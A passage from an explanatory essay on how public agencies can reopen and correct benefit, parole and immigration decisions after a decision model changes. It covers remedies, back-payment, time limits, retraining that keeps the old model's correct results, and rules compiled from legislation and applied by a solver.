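The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2015) went further by letting prisoners with older offences be considered under guidelines from 1972, although federal courts had declined to find it unconstitutional to apply the newer ones to them. The Commission aimed to complete the hearings in six months. It had earlier decided to treat all similarly situated prisoners alike for "administrative convenience", since the courts would otherwise have had to examine each claim separately. Applying the 1972 guidelines required extra hearing time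 and could not restore the lost years to prisoners who should have left earlier.

Agencies have also corrected benefit decisions on a much larger scale. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Social Security Administration had unlawfully restricted disability benefits for children. Adults whose condition didn't match the agency's list could still qualify through an individual assessment, but children couldn't. A settlement let families reopen refusals going back to 1980. The agency decided several hundred thousand old claims again and awarded benefits to more than 100,000 children. The old rule hadn't required officials to assess how a condition affected each child's daily life, so they often had to collect new evidence about events years in the past.

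The UK's Department for Work and Pensions made a different mistake when it moved people from older sickness benefits to Employment and Support Allowance from 2011. For many of them, it checked whether they qualified through their national insurance contributions, but not whether they could also get an income-related payment. It later reviewed about 600,000 cases and paid arrears of more than £600 million to about 118,000 people. About four in five reviews led to no payment, because the department couldn't tell from its records in advance who had lost money.

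Neither exercise involved a new model version, but both show when an agency is justified in redoing past decisions. In each, the agency had misapplied the law, it could identify the people affected, and each person's loss was large. A routine retraining that leaves accuracy unchanged usually doesn't meet those conditions, although it may be unfair to someone like Dev, who was refused on the same facts as an earlier successful claimant. If the law allows either result, the agency can reopen the refusals closest in time to the switch, because those people can most easily point to an identical case that was approved.

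### Re-running 50,000 refusals

Suppose an agency discovers that an old version of its model gave too little weight to evidence of mental illness. It uses a corrected version to re-run the 50,000 claims it refused under the old one, with the same stored inputs. The result changes to approval in 2,000 cases. Officials review these and overturn 1,200 of the refusals.

The agency then has to check the 48,000 claims that both versions refused. It draws a random sample of 2,000, and officials find that 20 of those refusals, or 1 percent, were wrong. At that rate, the re-run missed about 480 wrong refusals among the 48,000.

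| | Claims | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped to approval | 2,000 | 1,200 found |
| Refused by both versions | 48,000 | About 480 estimated |
| Total | 50,000 | About 1,680 |

The re-run found about 71 percent of the wrong refusals (1,200 of 1,680). This estimate is uncertain because the sample contained only 20 errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed is about 310 to 740, which means the re-run found between 62 and 79 percent. Without the sample, the agency might have announced that it had corrected every mistake.

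If the officials judged the claims properly, the corrected version was also wrong about 800 of the 2,000 it would now approve. Paying all 2,000 automatically would have been quicker, but 800 of the payments would have gone to people who didn't qualify. To make the reviews more reliable, the agency can mix the flipped claims with the random sample, hide both versions' recommendations from the officials, and have a second official decide some of the files independently.

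At two hours a file, reviewing the 2,000 flips takes 4,000 hours, or about 3.3 hours for each wrong refusal found. Reviewing all 48,000 others would take 96,000 hours, or 200 hours for each error found. If the sample suggests that 300 of the 480 errors are among the 6,000 claims just below the cut point, reviewing only that group would take 12,000 hours, or 40 hours for each error found. The agency can then offer the remaining claimants a review on request.

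The agency shouldn't leave the 480 wrong refusals uncorrected just because finding them is expensive. It knows that about 1 in 100 of the 48,000 refusals is wrong, so it can tell everyone who was refused about the fault, explain what kind of evidence was undervalued and make it easy to ask for another look.

### Notice, back-payment and time limits

A correction reaches more people if they don't have to apply for it. If the agency writes to the 1,200 people whose refusals it has overturned and pays only those who reply, a 70 percent response rate would leave 360 unpaid. People who are ill, homeless or afraid of the agency may be least likely to answer. In the *Zebley* exercise, families had to respond to a notice, and some had moved several times since the refusal. An agency that has a person's bank details and enough evidence should correct the decision before sending the letter.

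The letter should state which model version the agency used to decide the case, what was wrong with that version, the new decision and how the agency calculated the payment. It should also explain how to appeal. If the agency reviewed a refusal and didn't change it, the person still needs a letter, because otherwise they can't challenge the review.

Back-payment normally has to start from when the benefit should have begun. If each of the 1,200 people lost 400 a month for 18 months, the agency owes 8.64 million. Paying only from the date of the re-run would save the agency almost all of this money, but the people it wrongly refused would lose that amount because of its error.

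The UK's Employment and Support Allowance exercise shows how much the starting date matters. The department first planned to pay arrears only from 21 October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue, because a statute limits payments for periods before such a ruling. In July 2018, after a legal challenge, it agreed to pay from the date each person had moved to the new benefit, which could be as early as 2011.

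US Social Security rules limit how long the agency has to reopen most disability insurance decisions. It can reopen one for any reason within 12 months and for good cause within four years. A change of legal interpretation alone isn't good cause. But the agency can correct an unfavourable decision at any time if the mistake is clerical or visible on the face of the evidence it considered. If a model version counted the same wages twice, that mistake would fit the exception fairly well, but giving poorly chosen weights to correct facts might not.

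Time limits are especially hard to defend when the agency hid the fault. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Social Security Administration had used an unpublished policy to deny benefits to people with mental illness. Many missed the 60-day deadline for going to court. The Supreme Court let them sue anyway, because they couldn't have known about the policy when the deadline passed. Someone who never learned that an update changed their result is in a similar position, so an agency should count its own deadlines from the day it tells people about the fault.

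Full back-payment doesn't undo some harms, such as a family losing its home or a person going without medical treatment. People who missed the income-related allowance in Britain could also miss help that came with it, such as free dental care. An agency can pay interest and proven expenses, but it can't return time in detention or easily bring back someone it has deported. It should review the most urgent cases first, starting with people who are still detained or face removal, and suspend action against them until it has finished. If the 2,000 flipped claims take six months to review, processing them in order of file number could leave the people in greatest danger until last.

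### Withdrawing decisions that were too generous

The re-run in the example covered only refusals. If the agency also re-ran its approvals, it would probably find people whom the corrected version would refuse. A flip to refusal wouldn't prove that the original approval was wrong. Of the 2,000 flips to approval, 800 turned out to be mistaken.

German social law makes it easier to correct a wrongly refused benefit than to withdraw a wrongly granted one. Under section 44 of Book X of the Social Code, an authority that wrongly refused a benefit must normally correct the decision even after the time for appeal has passed, and must pay up to four years of arrears. Under section 45, the authority generally can't withdraw a benefit it wrongly granted if the person relied on the decision and that reliance deserves protection, which is often the case if they have already spent the money. People who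 deceived the authority or knew that the decision was wrong don't get this protection.

Other systems protect recipients less. In Britain, the government can recover Universal Credit overpayments even if its own officials caused them. US Social Security can seek repayment too, but must waive it if the person wasn't at fault and repayment would defeat the purpose of the benefit or be unfair.

A sensible rule for version changes would let people keep past payments unless they misled the agency. If a continuing benefit rests on a clear error, the agency could end it for the future, after notice, a human decision and time to adjust. If the law allowed either result, the approval wasn't an error and should stand until the person's circumstances change. Under the D.C. parole remedy, prisoners who already had a release date couldn't lose it by asking for a new decision. This protection is practical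 because people with good claims may not ask for a review if they fear losing what they have.

### Training a new version to keep correct results

Agencies would have fewer cases to reopen if updates caused fewer new errors. Ordinary retraining counts every mistake equally, whether or not the old version made it too. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. In simplified form, training then minimises

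new version's errors + *λ* × new version's errors on cases the old version got right,

where *λ* (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If *λ* is 0, this is ordinary retraining. If it is 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as one that the old version also made. To measure the effect, they calculate the share of the old version's correct results that the new version keeps.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims, of which the old version decided 800 correctly.

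| | Ordinary retraining | Retraining with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Old correct results kept | 750 (93.8%) | 785 (98.1%) |
| New errors | 50 | 15 |
| Old errors corrected | 75 | 30 |
| Correct results in total | 825 | 815 |

With the penalty, the new version gets ten fewer results right overall, but 35 fewer people go from a right result to a wrong one. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off in tests that included predictions of reoffending and credit risk. Yan and colleagues developed a related method for image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Their new model learns partly by imitating the old one, with more weight on the examples the old model classified correctly.

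The method fits the principle that an agency should repeat its correct decisions but not its mistakes. But it needs reliable correct answers. If the training data label past officials' decisions as correct, the penalty will also preserve their errors. The method helps little where the law allows two results, because the data record only one as right. An agency that rents a language model also usually can't retrain it. It can only ask the supplier to limit new errors, or refuse a version that makes too many on a fixed set of test cases.

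### Compiling the law into fixed rules

Another approach is to stop the language model from making the decision. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) propose using the model to draft rules from legislation and having experts check those rules against test cases. Software compiles the approved rules into logical formulas, and a program called a solver applies them to each person's facts. A later change to the language model can't alter the compiled rules, so the same facts give the same answer until someone issues new rules.

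All three work for Aethis, which develops the system and is piloting it in UK immigration cases, where solicitors make the final decisions. Their evidence therefore needs independent confirmation, although they have published the test scenarios and code.

They focus on rules with several layers of exceptions. One invented law requires space crew to have a pilot's licence and 500 hours of flying. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in all three runs. A solver will apply the last exemption if the formula contains it.

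Test results also changed over time for models whose names stayed the same. Between March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers on 68 questions about the space law, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 missed 2 of 58 insurance questions in March and none in April, and even an improvement like this creates a version effect.

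Simpson and colleagues report that their system answered all 225 questions in their own benchmark correctly, but it was running the same rules that served as the answer key. The score shows that the software executes its rules consistently, but not that a language model can translate a law into correct rules. Only 99 of the questions came from real UK immigration requirements, and the leading language models they tested also answered all of those correctly. The harder questions concerned an invented space law and insurance wording that an author who isn't a lawyer wrote for the test.

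A second test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks built by other researchers. The system was significantly more accurate overall than each of three leading language models. Its advantage was greatest on rules with several separate conditions. On simpler tasks, its accuracy depended mostly on the language model that turned the case text into facts for the solver.

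This protection is limited for agencies because the solver needs structured facts, such as "age 59" and "1,000 hours". If a language model reads a medical file and determines whether the claimant can lift 10 kg, an update can still change that answer and therefore the result. The agency would also have to freeze the version that extracts the facts, or have a person confirm them.

Compiled rules may also need new versions, because someone may find a mistake in them or the legislature may amend the law. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their system guarantees correct execution but not correct rules, and that independent experts haven't reviewed the generated rules against authoritative interpretations of the law. The approach suits conditions such as age, income and length of residence. It helps much less with a phrase like "well integrated", because someone first has to decide what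 the phrase means, and a fixed rule would then apply that interpretation to everyone.
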